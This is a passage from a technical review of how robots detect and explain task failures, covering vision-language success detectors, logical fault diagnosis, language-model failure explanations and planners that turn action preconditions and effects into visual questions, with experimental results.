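Du and colleagues replaced the separate detectors with a single question format. They cut recordings into clips of about seven seconds, kept eight frames from each, and paired every clip with a yes-or-no question. The correct answers came from human raters, who had marked when the task succeeded. They fine-tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model from DeepMind, on these examples separately for each of three domains: the simulated household, a real robot arm that inserted and removed gears, and videos people recorded with head-mounted cameras.

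For the first two domains, they compared Flamingo with purpose-built detectors from other teams. The table gives balanced accuracy, with two of the six gear tasks as examples.

| Test | Purpose-built detector | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Household, new recordings | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| Household, known tasks with new agents | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| Household, new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |
| Insert large gear, usual camera | 99.1% | 95.0% |
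| Insert large gear, different camera | 50.9% | 89.7% |
| Insert large gear, extra objects in view | 71.8% | 90.6% |
| Remove small gear, usual camera | 97.3% | 82.1% |
| Remove small gear, different camera | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Remove small gear, extra objects in view | 93.6% | 82.4% |

The purpose-built gear detectors did better under familiar conditions, although most of the recordings in those tests were also used for training. With the different camera, Flamingo lost at most 8 points on any gear task, while the purpose-built detectors lost between 11 and 48. Flamingo then did better than they did on five of the six tasks.

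New tasks are the most important test of the claim that one model can judge whatever people can describe. On these, the purpose-built detector performed at chance, and Flamingo scored only nine points above chance. On the head-camera videos, Flamingo scored 99% on the training material and 62% on new videos. Without fine-tuning, it scored 50%. The method still depended on human work in 2023, as people had labelled more than 100,000 gear recordings, each for all six tasks. A description of those six tasks' effects would fit on a single page, but recognising the effects would still require a program.

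Luo (2024), in *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, found that much less data can be enough if it comes from the test setting. A handful of recordings produced an accurate detector, but transfer to a different environment was difficult. Luo's model, a fine-tuned MiniGPT-4, handled reworded instructions well and visual changes less well.

### Making failures out of successes

A detector needs failures to learn from, but robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) produced failures without running a robot by pairing recordings of successful attempts with instructions for similar tasks. For example, a recording of a robot lifting a red block was paired with the instruction to lift a blue one. Because the robot's movements show no error, the model can detect the failure only by comparing them with the instruction.

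I-FailSense takes a few frames tiled into one image and outputs a word for success or failure. Three small classifiers also read the model's internal layers. The final result is a vote in which the model's answer counts twice and each classifier's counts once, so the classifiers can change the result only if all three disagree with the model. On simulated recordings of the kind it was trained on, I-FailSense reached 91% accuracy with one camera, while the best general model in the comparison reached 68%.

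Grislain and colleagues also tested it on 400 simulated failures of mostly different kinds, such as dropped objects, generated with the method used for AHA, a model that explains failures. It recognised 89% of them, but the test contained no successes, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%. Their results on real recordings suggest that this omission matters, because with two cameras the version trained only in simulation recognised about 92% of the failures and 32% of the successes. It therefore mostly answered "failure" on unfamiliar images. Training the classifiers further on real recordings raised accuracy from 62% to 74%, about the same as a general model achieved without such training.

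Pacaud and colleagues wanted a single model, Guardian, to check plans as well as executions. They defined the two tasks by what the model receives:

plan check: (first image, task, whole plan) → 0 or 1

execution check: (first image, last image, task, current subtask) → 0 or 1

Guardian checks the plan before the robot moves, so there is no last image. Neither line contains preconditions or effects, so Guardian has to rely on what it learned in training to decide whether opening the cabinet must come before reaching into it.

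Pacaud and colleagues built a more varied training set than that of I-FailSense. In a simulator, they altered the robot's movements, for example by keeping the gripper open. For real recordings, they changed the instruction, or replaced the last image with the first so that the robot appeared to have done nothing. They made faulty plans by swapping, deleting or inserting steps, and had a language model substitute wrong objects and locations. The dataset has more than 36,000 examples.

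They then tested Guardian on three sets of real recordings it had not been trained on. Its accuracy on executions was 0.86 on RoboFail (a set of hand-made failures from the failure-explaining system REFLECT), 0.77 on recordings of their own robot and 0.85 on RoboVQA. GPT-4o, an older general model from OpenAI, scored 0.80, 0.77 and 0.79. Two of the sets also contained plans, on which Guardian scored 0.70 and 0.89. I-FailSense, as released, scored between 0.43 and 0.53 on the executions in the same three sets, well below its 91% in simulation.

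Guardian's wrong verdicts usually began with a grounding error, meaning a wrong description of the images, even though it also had to infer what each subtask should achieve. It recognised 96% of the attempts in which nothing had happened, but only 61% of those in which the right object ended up in the wrong state or place. An annotator also read its written reasoning for 300 cases and looked for the first error in each wrong verdict. Depending on the test set, 68% to 93% of these first errors were grounding errors. In one example, Guardian did not notice that the robot had placed a pot on the wrong side of a burner.

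The verdicts were still good enough to help a robot. Pacaud and colleagues had a real arm put food in a box, arrange fruit and stack cups, with 20 normal runs of each task and 20 in which a person moved or swapped objects. These are the combined results:

| Detector | Successful normal runs | Successful disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Guardian's base model, without training on failures | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
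| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The untrained model hurt performance in the normal runs, according to Pacaud and colleagues because it was poor at telling success from failure. It still helped in the disturbed runs, because the robot nearly always failed those without a detector.

### Verdicts as rewards and as filters

Researchers also use a model's verdicts to choose training data. Du and colleagues used Flamingo to sort the gear recordings and trained policies to imitate only those it judged successful. The policies succeeded in 55% to 75% of trials, depending on the task. In a harder test with the large gear, the policy trained on Flamingo's selection succeeded in 30% of 100 trials and the one trained on the purpose-built detector's selection in 33%, so the modest gap in the detectors' accuracy had little effect on the result.

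*Large Reward Models* (2026) scores how much progress each recording shows and gives better recordings more weight in training. It reports gains on all four real tasks with a specialised scoring model. With a general model, the results were erratic. Success at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18%, while success at pulling a tissue from a box rose from 8% to 95%.

In reinforcement learning, a robot improves by trial and error and needs a reward after each attempt. A success detector can supply that reward in place of a person. In *RoboReward* (2026), a robot arm learned two tasks this way. Reward models that did better on a benchmark also produced better policies, but rewards from a human still worked best. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), a detector replaced the key a person had pressed to mark each success. The same robot was also trained with the RoboReward model for comparison.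 That model often confused near-successes with successes, and the robot's success rate did not improve reliably.

A missed failure does more damage when the detector supplies a reward than when it filters attempts, because the policy learns to repeat whatever earned the reward. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot learned to put a lid on a pot. A detector with an ordinary prompt often rewarded failed attempts, and the resulting policy was much weaker. With a prompt that the system optimised using demonstrations, the policy did as well as one trained with a hand-written success criterion. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 real videos and found that the best final scores were good enough to select and filter whole attempts, but that reinforcement learning needs a better detector because the policy can exploit its errors. They cite an experiment in which training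 against a fixed reward model increased both the number of successes and the number of times the robot took the wrong object.

### A familiar robot

RoboJev, a specialised detector that Chen released in October 2026, reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new recordings of the SO-101, a robot arm that also appeared in its training data. The model Chen started from scored 88.1% with the same images. Chen trained RoboJev on 52,598 recorded attempts from many robots. About 10,000 of these had labels from other AI models instead of people, and Chen kept such a label only when the models agreed with high confidence. A verdict takes 0.26 seconds on one high-end graphics processor, and a thousand verdicts cost about 19 cents in computing time.

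The model had not seen the 268 recordings before, but its training data included 1,388 others from the same collection, some of them made in the same physical environment. The result therefore supports the claim that if a laboratory labels a good number of its own robot's attempts, a model can sort later attempts quickly and cheaply. Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, found a similar benefit on a finer task, deciding which of two frames shows more progress. Google's Gemini 3 was right in 55% of simulated cases, where guessing gives 50%. A much smaller model was right in 94% after training on successes and failures of the same policy, from which it could learn the particular ways that policy fails.

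A test on a familiar robot can't show whether the detector has learned to judge success in general. For two of the eight SO-101 tasks, RoboJev's training data included no examples from that robot. On the 80 recordings of those two tasks, it scored 92.5%, barely above its starting model's 91.3%, while two general models from OpenAI scored 96.3% with fewer images. On 459 recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, RoboJev scored 78.2% and its starting model 79.4%, so the extra training had no measurable benefit there. These recordings cover only eight settings, fewer sources than in Navasardyan and colleagues' comparison across 14 datasets.

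RoboJev's probabilities were also less accurate on the unfamiliar recordings. They differed from the actual success rates by an average of about 15 percentage points, often because they were too low, compared with about 3 points on the familiar robot, the SO-101. A threshold that works on one robot may reject too many successful attempts on another, so Chen advises users to choose the threshold using labelled recordings from their own setting. Chen has not yet measured how well a robot learns with RoboJev's verdicts as rewards, and warns that a robot acting on them during an attempt could exploit their errors or stop too early.

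## Explaining a failure

Whether a robot should repeat a failed grasp depends on why it failed. Another attempt may work if the gripper missed the object, but not if the object is glued to the shelf or the gripper's motor has failed.

Researchers have looked for the causes of failures in two ways. In logical diagnosis, a program searches for faults or unseen events that would make an action model agree with the observations. Since 2023, other systems have used a language model or a vision-language model to write an explanation.

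### Diagnosis from an action model

For diagnosis, an action model also has to contain ways for actions to fail. Coruhlu (2021), in *Explainable Robotic Plan Execution Monitoring under Partial Observability*, a doctoral thesis about teams of kitchen robots, added broken robot parts to the model. Each effect gets an extra condition:

effect at step i + 1 ← action at step i, preconditions true at step i, all parts the action needs working at step i.

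A diagnosis is a set of assumptions of the form "this part broke at this step". A part counts as working unless the set includes its failure, and a broken part stays broken. Under these assumptions, the actions the robot carried out must lead from the starting state to everything it observed. Many sets usually meet this condition, so Coruhlu prefers the smallest, and among equally small sets, the one whose parts are most likely to break.

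Take the plan for fetching the cup, and suppose that the only camera covers the tabletop. Robot A needs its arm for opening, grasping and putting down, and its base for driving. As in Coruhlu's kitchen, it can drive with or without an object in its gripper. After the last action, the camera shows an empty table. Four single faults would account for this:

| Broken part | First action to fail | Where the cup is | Where Robot A is |
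|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Opening the cabinet | In the closed cabinet | At the table |
| Arm | Grasping the cup | In the open cabinet | At the table |
| Base | Driving to the table | In the gripper | At the cabinet |
| Arm | Putting the cup down | In the gripper | At the table |

The last two columns are as useful as the first two, because a planner needs a complete starting state and each diagnosis supplies the part that the camera can't observe.

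Suppose bases break more often than arms. The program then assumes that Robot A is stuck at the cabinet with the cup and sends Robot B to take the cup from Robot A's gripper and bring it to the table. Robot B carries out this plan, but the table is still empty afterward. If Robot A's base were the only broken part, Robot B would have succeeded. A broken arm on Robot A explains both observations, because Robot A would have driven to the table, and Robot B would have found no robot at the cabinet to take the cup from.

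### Revising a diagnosis

Coruhlu compares three ways of handling the new observation. Augmented diagnosis keeps the earlier assumption and adds another, for instance that Robot B's base is also broken. If both bases are assumed broken, no plan is possible unless somebody repairs one. Reset diagnosis discards the earlier assumption and the earlier observation. The program may then assume that only Robot B's base is broken and send Robot A again, although it had just concluded that Robot A couldn't drive. Revised diagnosis searches for the smallest set of faults that fits all the observations so far, which here is a broken arm on Robot A. The arm could have broken at any of three moments, and the cup's location depends on which. The program can pick one of these moments itself or let a person choose.

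The experiments simulated four robots that had to put 20 objects on a table. Each robot had two arms and a base, and two to six of these twelve parts broke during the run. There were 25 problems for each number of broken parts.

| Broken parts | Goal reached, reset | Goal reached, revised | Accuracy, reset | Accuracy, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 88% | 58.9% | 82.0% |
| 3 | 72% | 88% | 55.9% | 78.7% |
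| 4 | 52% | 84% | 45.7% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 32% | 76% | 25.4% | 66.4% |
| 6 | 20% | 68% | 23.0% | 54.7% |

Augmented diagnosis did far worse, reaching the goal in only 4% of the problems with six broken parts. Accuracy here is the number of correctly named faults divided by the number of actual or named faults, whichever is larger. For reset diagnosis, Coruhlu pooled the faults named in all rounds, so wrong guesses accumulated, which probably accounts for some of the gap. The robots often reached the goal with a partly wrong diagnosis, but Coruhlu still wants correct ones because somebody has to repair the broken parts before the next plan.

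A separate test with two robots compared revised diagnosis with making a new plan after every relevant discrepancy. With two broken parts, diagnosis raised the success rate from 80% to 92% and reduced the average number of new plans from 8.5 to 3.5. With three, it raised the success rate from 72% to 80% and reduced the number of new plans from 14.1 to 4.0. The version without diagnosis did worse even though it received the complete true state each time, while the other had to infer whatever it couldn't observe. Without any record of what had broken, the planner could keep assigning work to broken arms, much as PLANEX keeps reaching for the glued cup.

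Every fault in these tests was a broken part, and broken parts are the only causes in Coruhlu's model. If a person had taken the cup off the table, the diagnosis would still have been a broken arm or base. Adding "somebody took the cup" to the model as a possible event would give the table of hypotheses a fifth row. Coruhlu leaves outside events and unreliable actions to future work. Each addition would enlarge the search, and diagnosis time already grew exponentially with the number of broken parts.

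### Explanations for people

Often the robot can't fix the problem and a person has to help. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied what people without technical training need to know in that situation. Their simulated robot had to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter and stopped when something went wrong. Participants tried to identify the cause and choose a remedy. One group got no explanation, which was the usual practice with deployed robots. The others got one of four kinds:

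| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object. |
| Failed action and reason | It could not find the object because the object is hidden from view. |
| Last successful action and failed action | It finished scanning the objects but could not find the right one. |
| All three | It finished scanning but could not find the right object because that object is hidden from view. |

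The last kind helped most. Das and colleagues then trained a network to produce such sentences from the robot's internal state. In an office new to the network, the generated sentences worked as well as the hand-written ones. An earlier version of the work, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), cautions that even explanations that include the reason don't help every user.

An action model contains most of the information needed for such a sentence. For the half-open cabinet, a program could look up the last action, the next action and its false precondition, and report that the robot pulled the door but can't grasp the cup because the cup is not in view.

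Das and colleagues also warned against learning explanations only from what lay observers write. A robot may fail to grasp an object because its arm can't reach, because something hides the object, or because the vision program has outlined the object wrongly. These failures can look the same from outside, so explanations learned from lay observers can't distinguish them. The warning applies to much later work with vision-language models, which receive the same pictures as a lay observer.

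### A written record for a language model

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) turns the robot's sensor data into a written record at three levels of detail, then uses GPT-4 to identify what went wrong from that record.

The most detailed level is a scene graph, a list of objects and the relations between them. An object detector finds the objects in each camera image, and the system uses depth measurements to turn each one into a cloud of points in space. Fixed rules then determine which of eight relations hold between the objects. For example, one object counts as inside another if they are within 5 cm of each other and more than half of the first object's points lie within the second's outline. For objects whose state can change, such as a microwave, the system compares the image with a prepared list of states and picks the closest match. It labels sounds the same way, using a list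 that includes running water and something dropping.

The middle level keeps only the moments when the scene graph changes, a sound starts or stops, or the robot finishes a subgoal. Each moment becomes a few lines of text with the time, the action, and what is visible and audible. The top level contains only the observation at the end of each subgoal.

GPT-4 starts at the top level, where it receives the final observation for each subgoal and the question "Is the subgoal satisfied?" The first time it answers "no", it receives the middle level up to that point and has to explain what happened. In one example, a robot that is supposed to boil water tries to put the pot on the stove at 00:44, but its gripper is empty. The record for 00:36 contains the sound of something dropping, and GPT-4 concludes that the robot dropped the pot on the way.

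If every answer is "yes" and the task has still failed, the plan is probably wrong. GPT-4 then compares the plan with the final scene and a written description of success. In another run, the robot carried out each step correctly, but the plan had it put the pot on the fourth burner and turn on the second. Because Liu and colleagues supply the plan, their system can distinguish a wrong plan from a failure to carry it out, which a picture of a robot holding the wrong object can't do.

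The scene graph is a set of predicates, and the rules for "inside" and "on top of" ground these predicates. People also wrote down the goal of each task. Only the preconditions and effects of individual actions are missing, so GPT-4 has to infer them from action names such as "put pot in sink".

### Results on RoboFail

To test the system, Liu and colleagues built RoboFail, a collection of 100 failures in a household simulator and 30 with a real, remotely controlled arm in a toy kitchen. Two groups of three people compared each explanation with the labelled cause and decided by majority whether it was correct. The percentages imply 43 execution failures and 57 planning failures in simulation, and 16 and 14 with the real arm.

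| Correct explanations | Simulated execution | Simulated planning | Real execution | Real planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.4% | 84.2% | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| Without the stepwise questions | 46.5% | 61.4% | 43.8% | 71.4% |
| With only the top level of the record | 76.7% | 71.9% | 56.3% | 71.4% |
| Without sound | – | – | 50.0% | 78.6% |
| With captions from an image model | – | – | 6.3% | 35.7% |

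The stepwise questions made the largest difference in simulation. In one run, the robot failed to get an egg out of a fridge. When asked directly for the cause, GPT-4 answered only that the gripper held no egg. With the stepwise questions, it answered that the fridge was closed. A monitor with written preconditions would have detected this before the robot reached for the egg, because the precondition "fridge is open" would have been false.

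The simulated results depend on perfect perception, because the simulator supplied the true objects and their states. With a real camera and microphone, the share of correct explanations for execution failures fell by about 20 points, which Liu and colleagues attribute to perception errors. Sound made up for some of what the camera missed, such as a burner hidden under a pot, but the gain from 50.0% to 68.8% is a difference of only three recordings out of sixteen.

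RoboFail also contains only failures, so the experiments don't show how GPT-4 would have answered if the robot had succeeded. Every subgoal would have passed, and GPT-4 would still have been asked what was wrong with the plan.

### Explanations learned from generated failures

*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay et al., 2024) leaves out the written record and trains a vision-language model to explain failures directly from images. Training requires many failures with known causes, which a program called FailGen produces by altering successful runs in a simulator. Each run consists of a few key positions that the gripper passes through. FailGen changes one of them, checks that the task now fails, and fills in a sentence describing the change.

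FailGen can produce seven kinds of failure. The gripper can fail to close, lose its grip on the way, move slightly to one side of its target, turn by the wrong angle, or not turn at all. The robot can also carry out steps in the wrong order or handle the wrong object. Duan and colleagues obtained about 49,000 pairs of images and questions from 79 tasks. Each image is a grid with one row per camera and one column per moment. The model, AHA, outputs "yes" or "no", and adds a reason after a "no".

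They scored the reasons by comparing them with FailGen's sentences. One measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If *P* is the length of that series as a share of the model's answer, and *R* its length as a share of the reference, the score is

2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the reference is "the robot gripper rotated with an incorrect roll angle". An answer that replaces "roll" with "yaw" names the wrong axis but scores 0.89, because eight of its nine words match. The answer "the hand was tilted sideways" describes the right error in everyday words but scores 0.14. Duan and colleagues therefore also had another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judge whether the answer meant the same as the reference.

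| Test set | Measure | GPT-4o with five examples | AHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, same simulator | Verdict | 0.611 | 0.702 |
| | ROUGE-L | 0.226 | 0.446 |
| | Judged meaning | 0.776 | 0.768 |
| Different simulator | Verdict | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| | ROUGE-L | 0.341 | 0.600 |
| | Judged meaning | 0.630 | 0.633 |
| Real recordings from RoboFail | Verdict | 0.571 | 0.643 |
| | ROUGE-L | 0.236 | 0.280 |
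| | Judged meaning | 0.418 | 0.465 |

AHA's verdicts were better on all three sets, but the evidence that its explanations were better is weaker. In both simulators, AHA's word overlap was nearly double GPT-4o's while the judged meaning was about the same, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from having learned FailGen's phrasing. On the real recordings, AHA was slightly ahead on both measures.

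Duan and colleagues acknowledge that AHA's explanations stay close to the failures in its training data. If a cup is glued to the shelf, none of the seven causes applies, and the nearest one may be that the gripper lost its grip. Coruhlu's program is likewise limited to its list of broken parts, but a reader can look up that list. AHA's answers are free text, so a reader can't tell from their form how few causes the training covered.

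### Fewer written explanations

*Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ARMOR, a model meant to go beyond a fixed list of causes. A warehouse robot's log often records whether a transfer failed, but a person has to write down why. ARMOR therefore learns from thousands of labels for whether a transfer failed and a much smaller number of written explanations.

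ARMOR produces the verdict and the explanation in separate parts of the network, then revises both over several rounds, each time using its previous answers as additional input. The revision is meant to remove contradictions. In one example from an untrained model, the explanation was that the robot seemed to have moved the object to the other bin, but the verdict was "no". The verdict was right because the suction gripper had never lifted the object.

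At the end, ARMOR has several candidate answers and keeps the one with the lowest value of

uncertainty of the verdict + 0.1 × uncertainty of the explanation,

where uncertainty is low if the model gives nearly all its probability to one answer. This rule selects the most confident answer, which need not be the correct one. Qi and colleagues observed that the revisions usually adapt the explanation to the verdict, because the verdict is more reliable. When the verdict is wrong, the same process could produce a coherent explanation of a failure that never happened.

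On simulated tasks, ARMOR's verdicts were right 91.7% of the time, and its explanations scored 0.718 when judged on meaning. Ordinary training on the same data gave 72.6% and 0.550. On recordings from a real warehouse, ARMOR reached 73.3% and 0.503, compared with 65.0% and 0.407 for Claude 3.7 with three examples. In a second warehouse, the two models' explanations scored about the same, at 0.698 and 0.685. A Claude 3.7 model also judged the explanations.

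A model can recognise failures well and still explain them poorly. The variant with separate outputs but no revision gave the right verdict in 89.7% of cases on the simulated tasks, while its explanations scored only 0.460.

### What supports an explanation

The two approaches differ in what an engineer can do when an explanation is wrong. If there was at most one fault, Coruhlu's model and the empty table imply that Robot A's arm or base broke. If neither broke, there was more than one fault, or the model, the starting state or the observation is wrong. The engineer can check these possibilities, discover that a person took the cup, and add such events to the model.

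A vision-language model given a picture of an empty gripper might answer that the cup slipped because it was wet. That may be true, and a program with a list of robot parts would never have suggested it. But a missed grasp would fit the picture equally well, and the procedure has no step for comparing the two explanations. If the answer is wrong, the engineer has no premise to correct and can only change the question or the training data. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), a benchmark in which general models control a robot arm, asks the models to comment on their own failed runs and, for this reason, treats the comments as hypotheses.

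The system of Liu and colleagues falls in between. A reader can check the explanation about the dropped pot against the record, which contains the noise at 00:36 and an empty gripper soon after, but GPT-4's answer is not guaranteed to agree with the record. The record can also be wrong, though a false predicate would be just as much of a problem for a logical diagnosis.

Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, tested explanations of failures against known causes. In their simulation, one robot arm turns a key and holds it while another pushes the door. The door opens only if the push is strong enough and comes while the key is turned. When an attempt fails, the simulator's record shows whether an arm made a wrong movement, the push was too weak, one arm was late, or the push was both badly timed and too weak.

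Qwen3-VL 8B, a vision-language model, was given two frames of each attempt and asked, in several wordings, which arm had been late. For a late key arm, the model's score ranked an attempt with this failure above one with a weak push at a rate of 0.976 with one wording and 0.468 with another, where guessing gives 0.5. A simple classifier that read the model's internal values reached 0.987. The information was therefore present in the model, but whether it affected the answer depended on the wording of the question.

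Sometimes the sensor data doesn't contain the information needed to explain a failure. The required force varied from attempt to attempt, and no sensor measured it. When the key arm was late, the cameras and force sensors recorded the same thing whether or not the push would have been strong enough. The best possible score for telling these cases apart was exactly 0.5, so a confident answer from any model would have been a guess. Coruhlu's preference for the smallest set of faults would also mislead here, because it would always select the late arm alone. In the 119 attempts with both a late arm and too weak a push, correcting only the timing opened the door three times.

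### Whether explanations help the robot recover

An explanation can match the reference without helping the robot recover. Liu and colleagues tested whether explanations help by having GPT-4 write a plan to correct each failure, with and without the explanation. The plans worked for 79.1% of the simulated execution failures with the explanation and 41.9% without it. For planning failures, the figures were 80.7% and 56.1%. In one case, a mug didn't fit into a coffee machine because a cup was already inside. The plan based on the explanation removed the cup first, while the plan without it repeated the original steps.

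A higher share of correct explanations did not always come with more successful corrections, though. With only the top level of the record, 76.7% of the explanations for execution failures were correct and 51.2% of the corrections worked. Without the stepwise questions, 46.5% of the explanations were correct, but 60.5% of the corrections worked. GPT-4 also received the final scene and the goal when it wrote the new plan, and these were apparently often enough to produce a plan that worked. A correct explanation can also be unspecific. Knowing that the gripper is empty, for example, is less useful than knowing where the pot fell.

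Duan and colleagues compared AHA with GPT-4 models in three existing systems. In a system that used the explanations to improve reward functions for reinforcement learning, the success rate was about 22 percentage points higher with AHA. In a planner that received explanations of failed plans, it was about 37 points higher, over 30 trials. In a system that needed only a verdict on each subtask, it was 5 points higher. This suggests that the explanations mattered, but the tasks differed, and in the planner AHA also decided whether a finished plan met the goal. No version received AHA's verdicts without its explanations, so the results can't separate their effects. Qi and colleagues did not test recovery.

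The part of the robot that carries out the recovery must also be able to use the explanation. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) describes a model that passes corrections, as text and as symbols in the image, to a policy on a two-armed robot. The policy could not already follow the symbols, so one version of the system added training examples to teach it how.

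Bonin and colleagues measured the value of a correct diagnosis most directly, by replaying 386 failed attempts at the door with different corrections and allowing two tries for each. A program that always returned a single cause repaired 211. Another program checked only whether the two arms had acted at the same time. On the first try it corrected the timing if they hadn't and the force if they had, and on the second try it corrected both. It repaired 297, as many as a program that received the true cause from the simulator. Knowing the true cause saved time, though, because that program made 289 of its repairs on the first try, compared with 200 for the program that checked only timing.

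## The case for combining the two

In the door experiment, the simplest successful repair program worked because its programmers had picked a condition for it to check: whether the two arms had acted at the same time. Researchers who combine the two approaches to monitoring apply this idea more widely. They keep the expectations explicit, as the early monitors did, and use a learned model for the perception that those monitors lacked. Some also have a learned model write the expectations. For the moment after the robot has grasped the cup, the work could be divided in these ways:

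| Who writes the expectation | Expectation | How the system checks it |
|---|---|---|
| People, in an action model | Robot holds the cup | A vision-language model answers "Is the cup in the robot's hand?" |
| A language model, during the task | Robot is holding the cup | A vision-language model answers such a question several times a second |
| A vision-language model, during the task | Cup stays in the gripper | A program written by the model measures the distance between cup and gripper |

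### Turning effects into questions

In *Grounding Classical Task Planners via Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2023) took the expectations from the robot's planner, which already had a description of each action in PDDL, the standard notation for preconditions and effects. Their system, TPVQA, uses templates to turn each condition into a question, such as "Is the plate in the robot's hand?", and gives it to a vision-language model with the current camera image. The system checks the preconditions before an action, and if most are false, the planner makes a new plan. It checks the effects after the action, and if most are false, the robot tries again.

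They compared these questions with two generic ones that mention only the action. For each action in three household tasks, they had ten images of success and ten of failure, most of them made with the image generator DALL-E. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Question | Clean dishes | Serve breakfast | Eat an apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| About each precondition | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| "Is [action] possible?" | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
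| About each effect | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| "Was [action] successful?" | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

A robot that relied on generic questions, such as "Was wash plate successful?", completed fewer tasks than one that followed its plan without looking at anything. The model, ViLBERT, is weak by current standards, and it was trained on questions about ordinary photographs, which are much more like "Is the plate clean?" than like the generic questions.

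TPVQA goes by the majority of the model's answers because they often contradicted each other. The model might answer "yes" both when asked whether the apple was on the table and when asked whether it was in the robot's hand. But a majority is the wrong test for preconditions, which all have to hold. If a half-open cabinet door hides the cup, "cup is in view" is false, but the other four preconditions for the grasp can still be true. The grasp then passes the majority test, and the robot reaches for a cup it can't see.

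In DKPROMPT, the successor from 2024, Zhang and colleagues dropped the vote and used each answer to correct the planner's state:

1. Before an action, the system turns each precondition into a question about the current image.
2. The vision-language model answers "yes", "no" or, if unsure, "skip".
3. The system changes the state wherever an answer contradicts it. A "skip" changes nothing.
4. If a precondition is now false, the planner makes a new plan from the corrected state. Otherwise the robot acts.
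5. After the action, the system checks the effects in the same way, and replans if any are missing.

At the half-open cabinet, the model returns "no" when asked whether the cabinet is open and whether the cup is in view, and "skip" when asked whether the cup is in the cabinet. The system marks the cabinet as closed, deletes "cup is in view" and keeps "cup is in the cabinet". From this state, the planner's first step is to open the cabinet again, so no one had to program a response to half-open doors.

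As with PLANEX, the outcome still depends on the threshold for "open". If the model had classified the cabinet as open, the planner would have needed another action that brings the cup into view. The action table for the cup plan has no such action, so the robot would have had no plan even though it had identified exactly what was missing.

### Five household tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested DKPROMPT in a simulated house where actions often fail. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, lists the failure rates: grasping and cutting fail half the time, placing an object one time in five, and opening a door one time in ten. The initial plans had 4 to 12 steps. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot completed the task.

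| Task | Preconditions and effects | Effects only | Preconditions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boil water in a microwave | 66.7% | 50.0% | 17.6% |
| Bring in empty bottles | 90.0% | 93.8% | 75.0% |
| Cook a frozen pie | 60.9% | 26.7% | 35.0% |
| Halve an egg | 75.0% | 66.7% | 55.0% |
| Store firewood | 40.0% | 28.0% | 20.0% |
| Reported average | 66.5% | 53.0% | 41.5% |

Judging by the five results above it, the last average should be 40.5%, but this doesn't affect the order. Checking effects helped more than checking preconditions. Oloo and colleagues attribute this to the many failed grasps and cuts, which a robot can detect only afterwards. Precondition checks can catch problems that effect checks miss. If the robot drops an object while driving, the drive still has its intended effect, and the robot detects the loss only when it checks whether it can put the object down. The two checks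 together amount to immediate expectations, so they can miss damage to something that only a much later step needs.

DKPROMPT also completed more tasks than a robot that asked "Did the robot successfully [action]?", the question used by Du and colleagues. It also outperformed a robot that asked this after each action and asked before each action whether it was possible. All of these robots used GPT-4 for the answers and the same kind of planner, so the difference came from the questions they asked and how they could use the answers.

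### What the robot did not have to see

The trial made perception easier than it would be in a real house. Zhang and colleagues divided the predicates into three groups and sent only the first to the vision-language model:

| Group | Predicates | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | In view, open, closed, inside, on top, on the floor, halved, cooked | Vision-language model |
| Detectable without a camera | In hand, hand empty, hot | Given correctly by the simulator |
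| Not detectable | Turned on, filled, in the room, in the source | Assumed true |

The main effect of a grasp is that the object is in the robot's hand. The simulator supplied this information, so DKPROMPT could recognise the most common failure in the trial without relying on the vision-language model. According to Zhang and colleagues, the generic methods had the same access, but it is not obvious how they would use the information when asking only whether the whole action succeeded. Some of DKPROMPT's lead may come from the simulator rather than from better questions. A real robot could get the same information from its gripper, as the robot waiter with the mug does.

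Because of the assumption about the third group, DKPROMPT can miss failures. In the simulation, an attempt to switch on an appliance fails one time in ten, and DKPROMPT then continues as if the appliance were on. It can detect the failure only if a later condition, such as "hot", turns out to be false. The trial also included no people or other robots, so every failure resulted from one of the robot's own actions.

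On a real arm, the system did have to determine from camera images whether the gripper held something. In one demonstration, the robot tried to pick up a toy eggplant and missed. The vision-language model detected that the eggplant was on the table and not in the robot's hand, so the planner repeated the grasp. Earlier, the robot had dropped a container on the floor, and the planner sent it to look for another one.

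### Looking again

When an image doesn't show enough for a vision-language model to answer correctly, a robot can move its camera. VAP-TAMP, a system by Oloo and colleagues, prompts the model about each predicate in five different wordings. If the answers agree, the system also has the model check whether the view is good enough to judge, because five answers from the same bad image can agree and all be wrong. If the answers disagree or the view is poor, the model suggests a direction such as "left" or "closer", and the robot moves that way and repeats the questions.

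In 100 trials with a real mobile robot, 72 of which included at least one unexpected event, VAP-TAMP completed 88% of the tasks. OK-Robot, which also uses a vision-language model to handle problems but does not choose new views, completed 76%, and COWP completed 69%. The systems differ in other ways (COWP has no motion planning, for example), so the 12-point gap between VAP-TAMP and OK-Robot doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing new views. Most of VAP-TAMP's failures were arm and gripper errors.

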